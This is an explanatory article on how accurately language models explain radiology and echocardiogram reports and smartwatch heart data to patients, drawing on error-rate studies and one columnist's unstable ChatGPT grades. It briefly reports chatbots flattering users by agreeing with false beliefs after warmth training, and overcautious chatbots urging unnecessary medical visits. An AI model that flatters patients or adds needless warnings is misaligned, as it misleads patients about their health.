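Some researchers reward reassurance without asking whether it is justified. In *Large Language Models for Patient Education in Cardiovascular Imaging*, Marey, Pal and colleagues had radiologists grade chatbots' answers to 84 patient questions. An answer earned full marks for engagement if it was supportive and reassuring and encouraged patients to talk to clinicians. Both "neutral" and "anxiety-provoking" language received the lowest mark. This scale is reasonable for questions about preparing for a scan, which were part of the set, but it would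 penalize a model for plainly stating bad news when explaining results.

Making a model warmer may also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five LLMs, including GPT-4o, on conversations with answers rewritten to sound warmer but keep the same content. Errors on medical exam questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. Across four sets of questions, the gap between the warm and original models was largest when the user expressed sadness, at 11.9 points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth itself caused the problem. Nature published the study in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots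 make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026).

These were older models answering exam and trivia questions, and a model given the patient's report has less need to rely on memory. Hospitals are also more likely to request a warm tone in the prompt than to retrain a model, and the effect was smaller and less consistent in the two models that the researchers tested this way. But the models made the most errors when users expressed both an emotion and a false belief, as a frightened patient may do by writing "I'm sure it's nothing, right?"

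*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overly cautious chatbots can increase anxiety by recommending unnecessary medical visits or telling people to keep checking for unlikely symptoms.

### Two explanations of one finding

The following report and both explanations are invented illustrations.

> *Invented report.* Ejection fraction 45%, mildly reduced. No earlier study for comparison. Recommend review by the referring cardiologist.

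> *Illustration 1: too reassuring.* Good news! Your heart is pumping well. Your ejection fraction is 45%, just a touch below normal. This is very common and nothing to worry about. You can keep up your healthy habits and mention it at your next check-up.

> *Illustration 2: finding, uncertainty and next step.* Your heart's main pumping chamber is pumping out a little less blood than normal with each beat. The scan measured 45%. This measurement is not exact, so another scan could give a somewhat higher or lower number. The report does not give a cause, and there is no earlier scan to show whether this is new. The report recommends that the cardiologist who ordered the scan review the result. If you don't have an appointment, it's worth calling the office to ask when this will happen, even if you feel well.

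Both versions give the correct number, so a reviewer who only compared figures would pass both. The first version has three problems, each in a phrase that a kind person might use. It makes a severity error when it says that the heart is pumping well. "Nothing to worry about" is a fabrication, because the report contains no such judgment. It also replaces the cardiologist's review with advice to wait for a check-up.

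The second version is still fairly calm. It uses "a little less" to match the report's "mildly", and it doesn't mention heart failure, which the report does not diagnose. It tells the patient what is unknown and who can find out. It also avoids words such as "unlikely", which patients and doctors may interpret differently. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* found that LLMs' interpretations of such words were closer to those of lay people than to the definitions in clinical guidelines.

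The next step in the second version comes from the report. If the report had not recommended a review, the model would have had to invent a next step or leave the patient without advice, so a hospital would need to supply standard wording for such cases. Missing advice on next steps is a common problem. *AI Summaries Clarify Lung Screening Results* describes a survey of online volunteers in which AI summaries lowered self-rated anxiety, but urgency and next steps were still among the main things respondents needed to know.

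### The British Society of Echocardiography's view

Bennett and colleagues published the British Society of Echocardiography's statement on July 20, 2026, four days after the Xiamen study appeared. They rated AI tools on a nine-level scale of technology readiness, from early research at the lowest levels to readiness for clinical use at the highest. Automatic measurements of the heart, which most modern machines offer, reached level 9. Tools that draft reports or turn them into patient summaries were at level 1–2, and the society found none specific to echocardiography.

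That last finding was already out of date, because the NYU team had tested GPT-4 on echocardiogram reports two years earlier and the Xiamen system had reached patients that winter. Placing it a level or two higher would be easy to defend. The society's broader judgment is better supported, because one hospital's uncontrolled study, in which clinicians checked every explanation and the anxiety scores look wrong, is far from enough evidence for routine use.

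The society also consulted heart patients in Staffordshire and Leeds. They strongly supported AI that helps staff, but did not want it to replace their contact with staff. They also worried that staff might lack the skills to interpret its output.

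## Simplified radiology reports: error rates across many studies

Researchers have tested AI explanations of scan reports much more often than explanations of echocardiograms. In February 2026, Alabed and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Sheffield, published a systematic review of this work in The Lancet Digital Health. They estimated that 0.9% of simplified reports contain a clinically significant error, which is the closest the field has to a standard figure. However, the estimate comes from two studies of an old model, and counting the same errors differently would raise it by half.

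### What the review found

The team searched three medical databases and three preprint servers for work up to November 11, 2025. They included studies in which software rewrote radiology reports for patients, and lay people or clinicians judged the results. They excluded studies that looked only at conversations with chatbots. From 2,385 records, they included 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports, though a single MRI study supplied almost half of these reports. The judges were 121 clinicians and 387 lay people, 330 of them patients.

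OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 35 of the 38 studies, most often GPT-4. A few studies also tested models from Google, Anthropic and Microsoft or open models such as Llama. Most of the explanations were in English.

The simplified reports were much easier to read, at least according to the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

| Type of scan | School grade, original report | School grade, simplified report |
|---|---|---|
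| CT | 13.4 | 7.3 |
| X-ray | 12.4 | 7.3 |
| MRI | 12.5 | 7.5 |

This is a bigger improvement than in the NYU study, where the median fell by less than two grades. Alabed and colleagues advise some caution, because abbreviations, numbers and unusual punctuation can distort readability scores. The simplified reports were often longer than the originals because the models added definitions and analogies, which may help patients but give clinicians more to check.

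Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding at 2.16 out of 5 on average for the original reports and 4.04 for the simplified ones. Clinicians rated the simplified reports 4.45 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness. They gave lower scores on the two questions that matter most for unsupervised use, with 3.93 for suitability for release to patients and 3.79 for agreement that the explanation had no potential for harm. Only three studies included the question about release, and only six included the one about harm.

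None of the 38 studies followed explanations in routine care, and none looked at patients who put their own reports into an LLM.

### What the 0.9% counts

The higher of the review's two error rates, 7.2%, covers any inaccurate, missing or fabricated information and comes from 13 studies. Those studies found 353 faulty reports among 7,774, or 4.5%. The pooled rate of 7.2% is higher because the statistical method gives small studies more weight than their size alone would, and the smaller studies tended to find more errors. The 95% confidence interval of 5.1% to 10.0% describes the uncertainty about the average across studies, so a particular hospital's rate could easily fall outside it.

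The 0.9% is the rate of clinically significant errors (38 cases in 4,037 reports). The counts in two of the included studies add up to exactly these totals, so those studies are almost certainly the source.

In *Patient-Readable Radiology Report Summaries Generated via Large Language Model* (Sterling, Brann and colleagues, 2024), eight physicians compared 1,982 summaries with the original reports and judged all but 15 to be safe. They also rated 2.6% of the summaries, or about 50, as poor or very poor, so they must have considered most of those safe. The study came from Vital, which has an interest in the result because it sells hospitals software that shows patients their test results. When the company announced the paper, it named Sterling as its director of clinical innovation and research (Vital, 2024). Another of the four authors, Justin Schrager, co-founded the company.

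The other 23 cases come from *Patient-centered radiology reports with generative artificial intelligence* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2024). The team, at Yonsei University in Seoul, gave 685 spine MRI reports to GPT-3.5 and asked for a summary, a patient-friendly version and a recommended next step for each. Two radiologists checked the results for "artificial hallucinations", which they defined as unrelated insertions or newly created medical conditions, so leaving out a tumor would not count.

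The team described all 23 hallucinations as having clinically significant implications, though some seem trivial, such as calling an MRI scan an X-ray or CT. Others were alarming, such as GPT-3.5 expanding "HLD", short for herniated lumbar disc, into "high-grade dysplasia", a term for abnormal cells that can turn into cancer.

The 0.9% therefore combines summaries that physicians did not consider safe with hallucinations that radiologists considered significant. Its denominator also includes 1,370 texts from Seoul that were not written for patients. Without those texts, the rate is 38/2,667, or 1.4%. For every 10,000 patients, that means about 140 with a significant error instead of about 90.

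Both studies used GPT-3.5. Clinicians in the review rated its accuracy at 4.09, compared with 4.77 for GPT-4, so today's models may well have a much lower error rate. We can't tell how much lower from the 0.9% figure, and half of the sample behind it provides no information about omissions.

### One set of explanations, several error rates

The Seoul study shows that the error rate for the same explanations can vary widely depending on what is counted. Of the 23 hallucinations, 14 appeared only in the patient-friendly report and nine appeared in all three texts. Assuming that each came from a different scan, 41 texts contained a hallucination (14 + 9 × 3). The radiologists separately counted 152 "potentially harmful expressions".

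| What the rate describes | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per text of any kind | 23 / 2,055 | 1.1% |
| Texts of any kind with a hallucination | 41 / 2,055 | 2.0% |
| Patient-friendly reports with a hallucination | 23 / 685 | 3.4% |
| Hallucinations and "potentially harmful expressions" per text | 175 / 2,055 | 8.5% |

Park and colleagues report the first figure. A patient would care about the third figure, which is three times as high. The fourth overstates the harm, because many of the "potentially harmful expressions" were ordinary simplifications, such as "dye" for the contrast agent that makes tissue show up on a scan. The researchers noted that these phrases generally caused no problems.

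Whether omissions count as errors can change an error rate even more. In *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline for simplification*, radiologists checked explanations of 100 CT reports from patients with bowel cancer. The reported accuracy was 97%, and no explanation missed a finding about the cancer or one that called for action, but 39% left out a minor incidental finding. The error rate is 3% without these omissions and about 40% with them. Most readers would forgive the omission of a kidney cyst, but six of the missing findings were lung lesions. Bowel cancer can spread to the lungs, so a patient might reasonably want to know about those lesions even if the radiologist thought them unimportant.

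Reporting each type of error separately is useful, but readers also need to know how much the errors overlap. Hellmich (2025), writing for the Technical University of Munich, reports that 6% of AI-generated "findings" for cancer patients contained inaccuracies, 7% omitted something and 3% added something. Depending on the overlap, the share with at least one error could be anywhere from 7% to 16%. The denominator is also slightly unclear, because "findings" is probably a translation of the German word *Befund*, which can mean either a single finding or a whole report. Staff corrected the errors before patients saw the texts.

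Some studies report errors per sentence. In the 2024 heart MRI study, GPT-4 explained 20 reports three times each, and radiologists marked 25 of the 2,252 sentences as incorrect or incomplete. That is 1.1%, though the paper misprints it as 0.01%. The explanations averaged about 38 sentences, so if the 25 faulty ones were scattered at random, about a third of the explanations would contain at least one. Because patients read the whole explanation, the rate per sentence greatly understates their chance of seeing an error.

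The number of raters also matters. In that study, one radiologist marked 9 sentences and the other marked 15. With a single rater, the study could have reported either number, and if it had counted only the errors both radiologists marked, it might have reported fewer than 9.

Finally, an explanation can mislead without containing an obvious mistake. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* (Magni, Pavan and colleagues, 2026), 20 physicians judged ChatGPT's versions of ten mammogram and ultrasound reports. They found no major errors, such as a missing side of the body or a wrong cancer-risk category, but considered the explanation potentially misleading in 10.5% of their 200 evaluations.

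### Accurate facts with the wrong emphasis

*Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* (Sunshine, Honce and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the Colorado study, in which four neuroradiologists each judged GPT-4's summaries of the same 30 reports. Of the 120 responses, none noted a fabrication and only 5% noted missing information. But 12% noted that a summary overemphasized something minor, and 18% that it underemphasized something significant, including blocked arteries and compressed nerve roots. These errors of emphasis were the main problem, and a count of fabrications would also have missed them. They occurred even though the prompt explicitly told ChatGPT not to downplay or exaggerate abnormalities.

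The 18% is a share of responses, not of summaries. The radiologists' 22 complaints could have concerned as few as six of the 30 summaries (20%), if they overlapped as much as possible, or as many as 22 (73%), if no two were about the same summary.

In the heart MRI study, Salam and colleagues also found no fabrications, but 21 of the radiologists' 34 comments concerned misinterpreted medical terms. Most of these misinterpretations understated how serious a finding was, which could falsely reassure patients. GPT-4 described a heart wall 19 mm thick as "a bit thick", although a healthy wall is roughly half that thickness. Another explanation correctly described scar tissue from a heart attack but ended by calling the left side of the heart "mostly normal".

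Four patient volunteers in Colorado read each original report and its summary. In 108 of 118 responses, they said the summary clarified the report. The researchers also asked them for the main point of each text and compared their answers with the radiologists'.

| Patients' responses | Original report | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that they understood | 26% | 98% |
| Main point matched the radiologists' | 60% | 74% |

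With the summaries, the volunteers' confidence rose by 72 percentage points, but their correct answers rose by only 14. They had understood the original reports better than they thought, whereas with the summaries they were almost always confident but missed the main point about a quarter of the time. This is a serious drawback for unsupervised explanations, because patients who feel sure they understand have little reason to ask someone.

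In 7 of 119 comparisons, a volunteer's answer moved further from the radiologists' after the volunteer read the summary. Honce described this to UCHealth as a "relatively small but significant group of patients", but all the answers came from the same four people, so the study can't show how many patients would have this problem. As in the Xiamen study, everyone read the original report first, which may explain some of the improvement.

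### Harm ratings that assume a clinician will check

*Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, from St Mark's Hospital in London, evaluated GPT-4o's summaries of 250 consecutive MRI reports. A perianal fistula is an abnormal tunnel between the bowel and the skin near the anus. Radiologists, surgeons and gastroenterologists compared the summaries with the original reports and found discrepancies in 15.2% and hallucinations in 11.6%. They considered only 2.4% harmful, all mildly.

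The last figure assumes a safeguard that unsupervised interpretation removes. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* explains that no hallucination counted as moderately or severely harmful because clinicians would have to verify the summary before making any decision about care. Without that check, some of the errors would probably remain mild. A patient who reads that the fistula is on the wrong side may be confused, but the surgeon will still work from the original report. Other errors could matter more, such as references to active Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel disease, in summaries for patients whose fistulas had a different cause.

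Most of the hallucinations were in descriptions that located the fistula on a clock face, such as "at 6 o'clock". The team had asked GPT-4o for these because patients in an earlier pilot found them helpful, but they also gave the model more chances to be wrong. The pilot had found no hallucinations, but it included only 16 patients, too few to rule them out.

The 61 patients in the randomized part of the study rated the AI summaries as more readable than the originals, by 1.2 points out of 5 for a simple fistula and 1.8 for a complex one. They trusted both texts equally. But each patient saw only one of two cases, and clinicians had reviewed the summaries first, so the ratings don't show how patients would have reacted to the 29 summaries with hallucinations, though their equal trust suggests they might not have been suspicious.

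### Other models and other tasks

All but three of the studies in the review used GPT models, so its averages are a poor guide to the small open models that some hospitals may prefer because they can run them on their own computers. Researchers at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid tested six such models from four families. Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) described the study in November. The largest model had seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which is tiny by current standards.

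The Madrid team used 50 reports based on family medicine cases rather than scans. Experts in accessible writing adapted each report three times, and the researchers used these 150 versions to train and evaluate the models. All four model families removed important clinical details, invented or altered facts, and produced incoherent passages. Incoherence hardly appears in the GPT studies, and it may be the least dangerous of the three because patients can notice it themselves. *Healthcare in Europe* gives no error rates, so we can't tell how much worse these models are than GPT-4o. Llama-3.2-3B had the best balance of efficiency and performance, while RigoChat-v2-7B wrote better and more readable texts.

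A large study of GPT-4o had more encouraging results. According to Mass General Brigham's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy*, the model simplified 500 reports of brain MRIs, spine MRIs and head CTs, and two neuroradiologists independently checked for omissions, hallucinations and imprecise wording. The hospital group describes the rates of clinically relevant errors as "low" but gives no numbers. A 1% rate would mean errors in five reports, which some readers may not consider low.

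The underlying paper's title refers to neuroradiology "impressions", the short conclusions at the end of reports, in which the radiologist has already picked out what matters. If GPT-4o received only this part, its task was easier than choosing which findings to keep from a full report. A low omission rate would then be weak evidence about omissions from full reports like those of the bowel cancer patients.

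The team also had GPT-4o translate some of the explanations into Spanish. Medical interpreters who didn't know which translations were human rated GPT-4o's and the human ones about equally. Machine translation could help patients whom the English-language studies leave out, but it makes supervision harder because a clinician who doesn't read Spanish can't check the final text.

There is still little evidence on newer models. Honce had hoped that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, would write more accurate summaries. AuntMinnie's *LLM could help translate radiology reports for patients* describes a test of one, OpenAI's o1, on 30 emergency scan reports. Three radiologists rated the explanations "extremely accurate" or "very accurate" in 69 of 90 evaluations, and considered all but one useful to patients. The rating scale alone doesn't show whether the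 other 21 evaluations reflect small imprecisions or serious errors. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026) included 800 patients, more than twice as many as all the studies in the Sheffield review combined, but its main subject was readability.

### Different explanations of the same report

Most of these error rates are based on one explanation per report, although an LLM may explain the same report differently the next time. In an early study, *ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow*, researchers gave three reports to the December 2022 version of ChatGPT and restarted it 15 times for each, because the website offered no way to make the output consistent.

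Salam and colleagues later measured the variation in their heart MRI study by starting a new chat before each of three runs and calculating how closely the ratings of the three explanations agreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, agreement was 0.62 for lay readers' ratings of understandability and 0.53 for radiologists' ratings of correctness, which the team called moderate. The second figure is unreliable because the radiologists gave the top mark in 113 of 120 ratings, so it depends on where the other seven fell. It still suggests that an explanation can be fully correct on one run and slightly wrong on the next.

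If a model makes a serious error on a certain report in one run out of three, a study that generates only one explanation of that report has a two-in-three chance of recording it as safe. Over a large sample, these chance results balance out, so testing each report once still gives a fair estimate of the average error rate. But it can't show whether the errors are concentrated in a few difficult reports or could occur in any of them. A hospital would want to know this because it could send only the difficult reports to a clinician if they were recognizable, but would have to check everything if errors could occur anywhere.

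Variation also makes a clinician's approval less useful. If a portal generates a new explanation each time the patient opens the result, the patient may never see the text the clinician approved. The hospital can avoid this by storing the approved version and showing only that. Patients who use a chatbot at home have no approved version. In the example above, someone who asked three times would have a 70% chance of getting the serious error at least once.

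## ChatGPT Health and Apple Watch data: reading monitors and wearables

When an LLM explains a radiology report, it puts a specialist's conclusions into plain language, but with smartwatch data it has to interpret the numbers itself. On January 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a version of the chatbot that could connect to people's health data and apps. Later that month, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, gave it ten years of Apple Watch data and asked it to grade his heart, and it gave him an F. His column also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

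### From F to B on the same data

Fowler's Apple Health app held 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. When he first asked for recommendations and red flags, ChatGPT advised him to ask his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate, but praised his sleep and activity. He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and got the F. When he questioned the grade, ChatGPT called it a "blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data" and suggested connecting his medical records, after which the grade rose to a D.

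Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F. He considered Fowler's risk of a heart attack so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research who studies AI in medicine, called the analysis "baseless".

Fowler then kept repeating the question, and ChatGPT's grades ranged from F to B. Anthropic's Claude first gave him a C, then grades between C and B− when he repeated the request. His heart had not changed between questions, so most of ChatGPT's grades must have been wrong, whatever the right one was. The rise from F to D is also weak evidence of the medical records' value, since chance alone could have produced it and Fowler had reworded the question.

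One problem is that a letter grade for the heart has no medical definition. Doctors have formulas that estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and a few other facts. ChatGPT had Fowler's blood pressure and cholesterol, but it based much of its poor assessment on two figures from the watch. It could also have declined to give a grade, as both chatbots did when asked at what age he might die.

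### An estimate treated as a measurement

The first figure was VO2 max, the most oxygen a person's body can use during hard exercise, in milliliters per kilogram of body weight per minute. It is a good predictor of heart disease and early death. Measuring it requires a mask and a treadmill that gets steeper until the person can't continue. An Apple Watch measures how the heart rate responds to outdoor walks, runs and hikes, and extrapolates to maximum effort. Heat, coffee or a heavy bag can raise the heart rate during a walk, so the watch may underestimate the person's fitness.

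*Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the watch's estimates with a treadmill test in 35 healthy adults. The watch put only 14% of them in the right fitness band for their age and sex, and 51% at least two bands away. *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* (Lambe, O'Grady and colleagues, 2025), *Assessing the Accuracy of Smartwatch-Based Estimation of Maximum Oxygen Uptake* and *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* are similar studies of other watches.

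| Watch | Average difference from the laboratory value | Average size of the error, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 7 | −4.5 | 15.8% |
| Apple Watch, mostly Series 9 and Ultra 2 | −6.1 | 13.3% |
| Apple Watch Series 10 | −6.3 | 13.2% |
| Google Pixel Watch 3 | −0.5 | 8.7% |

Fowler reported that the estimates run low by an average of 13%. That is probably the 13.3% in the table, which counts errors in both directions. The average shortfall in that study was about 12%, so the mistake is small and matters much less than the spread between individuals. In the Series 10 study, about 95% of readings would fall between 18 units below the true value and 6 above it. A watch reading of 40 could therefore mean a true value anywhere from 34 to 58. That range is almost seven times as wide as the 3.5-unit difference that other research, cited by Lambe and colleagues, links to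 an 11% difference in the risk of death.

The studies tested small groups of mostly fit people, whose average age in the Series 10 study was 23. Among that study's ten less fit participants, the watch read only 2.4 units too low on average, and the Series 7 researchers found that it tended to overestimate the fitness of people in poor shape. So Fowler's reading could have been too low or too high, and a reading that is too high might falsely reassure an unfit person. Apple told Fowler that it has validated its fitness estimates, and its own study found a much smaller average error of 1 to 1.5 units.

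Lambe and colleagues think the estimates could still be useful in research on large groups. Individual errors tend to average out across many people, but not in a grade for one man.

### Noisy signals and new watches

The second figure was heart-rate variability, a measure of how much the time between heartbeats varies. Topol told Fowler that it was too fuzzy to be the "main driver" of an assessment. One reason is that small faults in detecting beats can change it a lot. For example, if five gaps between beats last 960, 1,040, 980, 1,020 and 1,000 milliseconds, their standard deviation, a common measure of variability, is 28 milliseconds. If the watch misses the beat between the last two gaps, it records them as one gap of 2,020 milliseconds, and the standard deviation rises to about 446. Software can easily discard an error that large, but smaller timing errors are harder to detect. Sleep,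 alcohol and breathing also affect the figure from day to day.

Fowler found another fault when he had ChatGPT plot his resting heart rate over the decade. The line swung whenever he got a new watch, which suggests that the devices weren't measuring in the same way. Apple told him that it keeps improving these measurements, which makes new readings harder to compare with old ones. ChatGPT still treated the data as a clear health signal. The "notable increase" it had warned him about may have come partly from a change of watch, though the column doesn't establish this.

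The VO2 max record has similar breaks. Apple introduced the estimate in September 2017 and updated the algorithm in 2021, according to Lambe and colleagues. Fowler's data therefore could not have contained ten years of estimates, and a shift in 2021 might have come from the software. Changing brands could cause a bigger jump. Judging by the averages in the table, someone who switched from an Apple Watch to a Pixel Watch might appear to gain almost six units of VO2 max, although the two studies tested different people.

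ChatGPT also failed to retain facts about Fowler between conversations, including his age, his sex and some recent vital signs, and sometimes didn't use blood tests it could access. This makes the other faults worse, because a model needs age and sex to interpret even a perfect VO2 max measurement. A value that is ordinary for a man of 25 would be excellent for a woman of 60.

Larger tests suggest that these weaknesses aren't peculiar to Fowler's data. In *WearableQA*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 LLMs 4,084 multiple-choice questions about the records of 200 real wearers, with up to 500 days of data each. The models scored between 19.6% and 72.9%, compared with 10% for guessing, and generally had trouble working out answers from the raw measurements. But the benchmark's answers are calculated from the recorded numbers, so a model could score 100% and still mistake a change caused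 by a new watch for a sign of a new illness.

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small LLMs explain unusual days in students' phone and activity data. Across 14,922 explanations, the models routinely attributed these days to causes the data didn't support, such as stress or fatigue. Giving them more data didn't reliably help. Telling them to stay within the evidence helped somewhat, though how much varied by model.

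Topol argued that reading such data properly requires a dedicated model that allows for noise and links the signals to people's later health. Researchers are building models of this kind. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) describes one, SensorFM, which was trained on Fitbit and Pixel Watch data and might not work on other brands without adaptation. The researchers also want future tests to check such models against clinically verified outcomes.

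### The replies, and a happier account

OpenAI told Fowler that it couldn't reproduce the wild swings. It suggested that ChatGPT might weigh data sources "slightly differently" in different conversations, which seems too mild a phrase for grades that ranged from F to B. The company said it was working on more stable answers before a wider release and had limited the product to a wait list to learn from early users. Anthropic replied that chatbots' outputs naturally vary, and that Claude had no special health version and could offer only general context. Both companies stressed that their products don't diagnose and are meant to help people prepare for appointments or plan workouts. Fowler answered that he had asked an obvious question, how he was doing, and that a chatbot that couldn't answer it should have told him so.

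MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* reports a much better experience, which Amy Gleason, an adviser at the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, described at an event in San Francisco the day after the column appeared. Her daughter Morgan, 27, has a rare autoimmune disease. A clinical trial had turned Morgan down because she also had ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. She uploaded her records to ChatGPT Health and asked it to find another trial. It found the same one and suggested that she probably had a milder type of colitis that wouldn't exclude her. It also found an old note on a tonsil biopsy recommending a check for autoimmune disease, which no one had noticed during the 15 months it took to diagnose her.

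The two accounts are broadly compatible because the tasks were so different. Morgan's records contained clinicians' written findings, and anyone can check whether the biopsy note is there. Fowler's data were mostly unexplained numbers. The suggestion about Morgan's type of colitis went well beyond finding a note, and MedCity News doesn't report whether a doctor confirmed it or whether the trial accepted her. Gleason recommended using these tools with a clinician.

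OpenAI opened the product to all US adults that July. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes newer models and extensive testing by physicians using connected health data, and warns that ChatGPT can still make mistakes. It gives no figures on whether the same watch data now get the same assessment each time. Android users got access in November, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*.

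### What one person's test can show

One test is enough to prove that a failure can happen. A few repeated questions showed that the grades were unstable, whatever the true condition of Fowler's heart. The jumps in his heart-rate chart are similarly good evidence that software needs to check for a change of device.

Fowler tested only his own data, so his results can't establish how often such failures happen. A columnist is also more likely to write about an F than about a sensible answer. He had no reference grade, because his doctor judged his risk of a heart attack, which is related to fitness but isn't the same thing. OpenAI has since replaced the models. His question also didn't concern emergencies, which a separate triage study of ChatGPT Health examined.

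A proper study would recruit several hundred people, including some with heart disease, have cardiologists assess them independently, and ask the chatbot the same question several times about each person. It could also relabel part of the data as coming from a new watch, or shift the readings by a known amount, and see whether the assessment changed. The most important group would be people who are ill but get a B, because a good grade would give them no reason to consult anyone about it, as Fowler could when he sent his F to his doctor and a famous cardiologist.

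### DeepRhythmAI: software tested on one signal

Software that reads a single signal is much easier to test, because experts can agree on the right answer. In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues tested DeepRhythmAI, a program from the Polish company Medicalgorithmics that labels every heartbeat in an ambulatory monitor's recording.

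The team used recordings from 14,606 US patients, who wore a monitor for an average of 14 days. Technicians had already analyzed these recordings as part of normal care, with help from older software. The researchers ran DeepRhythmAI on the same recordings and selected 5,235 short strips, mostly ones where the AI, the technicians or both had found an abnormal rhythm. Panels of three experts then labeled each strip beat by beat without knowing what the AI or the technicians had found.

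The main comparison covered critical arrhythmias, such as a pause of at least 3.5 seconds between heartbeats, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes) lasting at least 30 seconds, and ventricular tachycardia (a fast, potentially deadly rhythm) lasting at least 10 seconds.

| Critical arrhythmias | DeepRhythmAI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of true cases found) | 98.6% | 80.3% |
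| Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| False alarms per 1,000 days of recording | 12 | 5 |

The technicians missed 14 times as many diagnoses as the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms, about one for every six recordings, compared with one for every 14 for the technicians.

The study may overstate the sensitivity of both the AI and the technicians, because an arrhythmia that both missed never reached the panels. The results apply to this program on a two-lead monitor, which records more than a watch does. Some of the authors worked for the maker, and the lead author, Linda Johnson, had received consulting fees from it, according to a disclosure by Lund University. Even so, the study is far stronger evidence than any available for a chatbot's reading of watch data.

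DeepRhythmAI replaces the technician and reports to a physician, who confirms or rejects the episodes it has selected. The physician's review protects patients from false alarms but not from missed episodes, because nobody looks at the rest of the recording. Johnson and colleagues therefore argue that such a program has to miss almost nothing, while some extra false alarms are acceptable. That trade-off would be much less attractive if the alarms went straight to patients.

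*A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (Kontou, Miroshnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which first identifies stretches of the ECG that are too noisy to interpret and either excludes them or marks them for the clinician. It shows a confidence score with each finding, and clinicians can change the findings before completing the report. ChatGPT's analysis of Fowler's heart rate had no equivalent check for noisy data.

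### Why most alarms can be false

DeepRhythmAI detected 98.0% of ventricular tachycardia cases and correctly ruled it out in 98.2% of patients without it. Only 27.2% of its alarms were correct, which is normal when a condition is rare.

Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a condition that 0.5% of them have. The test correctly detects 95% of people with the condition (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 98% of people without it (its specificity).

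| Illustrative example | Have the condition | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 48 | 199 | 247 |
| No alarm | 2 | 9,751 | 9,753 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 48 of the 247 alarms are right, or about one in five. The healthy group is so large that 2% of it far outnumbers almost everyone who is ill. In general, with prevalence *p*, the share of alarms that are right is:

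sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

If 10% of the people had the condition, the same test would give 950 true alarms and 180 false ones, so 84% of alarms would be right. The share of correct alarms in a cardiology clinic is therefore a poor guide for healthy people who wear a watch out of curiosity. Better specificity would help them most, since raising it from 98% to 99.8% would cut the false alarms in the table from 199 to 20.

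Wearables also test repeatedly, so false alarms add up as they do across a panel of blood tests. If a watch ran this test monthly, a healthy person would have about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

A physician who receives the alarms has to review 247 recordings instead of 10,000. If the alarms go to the patients instead, 199 healthy people are told that they may have a heart condition. In both cases, the two people whose condition the test missed are not alerted.

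### How to word an uncertain reading

Lee and Calvo (2026), in *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*, warn of an "illusion of objectivity". People tend to trust a sensor more than an opinion, so a guess based on sensor data can sound like a fact. "You are stressed" is such a guess, because the watch has only detected something like a fast heartbeat. They suggest wording such as "heightened arousal detected; any recent exercise?" and letting the user choose an explanation, such as exercise, a meeting or anxiety. The paper is a design proposal, and they haven't tested the wording on users. "Heightened arousal" is still an interpretation, and it's an odd phrase to show users. "Your heart rate was higher than usual this afternoon" would be closer to what the watch measured.

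Lee and Calvo also distinguish answers that a user has requested from alerts that the user didn't ask for. An alert may reach someone who is busy or already anxious, and the worry can raise their heart rate further and seem to confirm the alert. This applies to ChatGPT, which may send updates on its own when it detects a new trend in Apple Health data, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. Switching to a new watch could produce such a trend. Lee and Calvo recommend reserving continuous alerts for higher risks and letting users correct the system, so that someone could reply, for example, that they changed watches in March.

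They also propose that the system show fewer numbers and use softer language when it detects that a user may be anxious. This is harder to accept, because the system would have to infer the anxiety from the same ambiguous signals, and softer language could hide a finding that needs attention. The advice on what to do next should be equally clear however the user feels.

Zhu and colleagues propose separating what the sensors observed, what the system infers and what remains unknown. The two invented messages below illustrate this.

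> *Illustration 1 (a trend).* Your recorded resting heart rate averaged 58 until March and has averaged 64 since. The change began the week you switched to a new watch, so the watch may be the cause. If you still have the old one, you could wear both for a few days. If they agree, it would be worth mentioning the change to your doctor.

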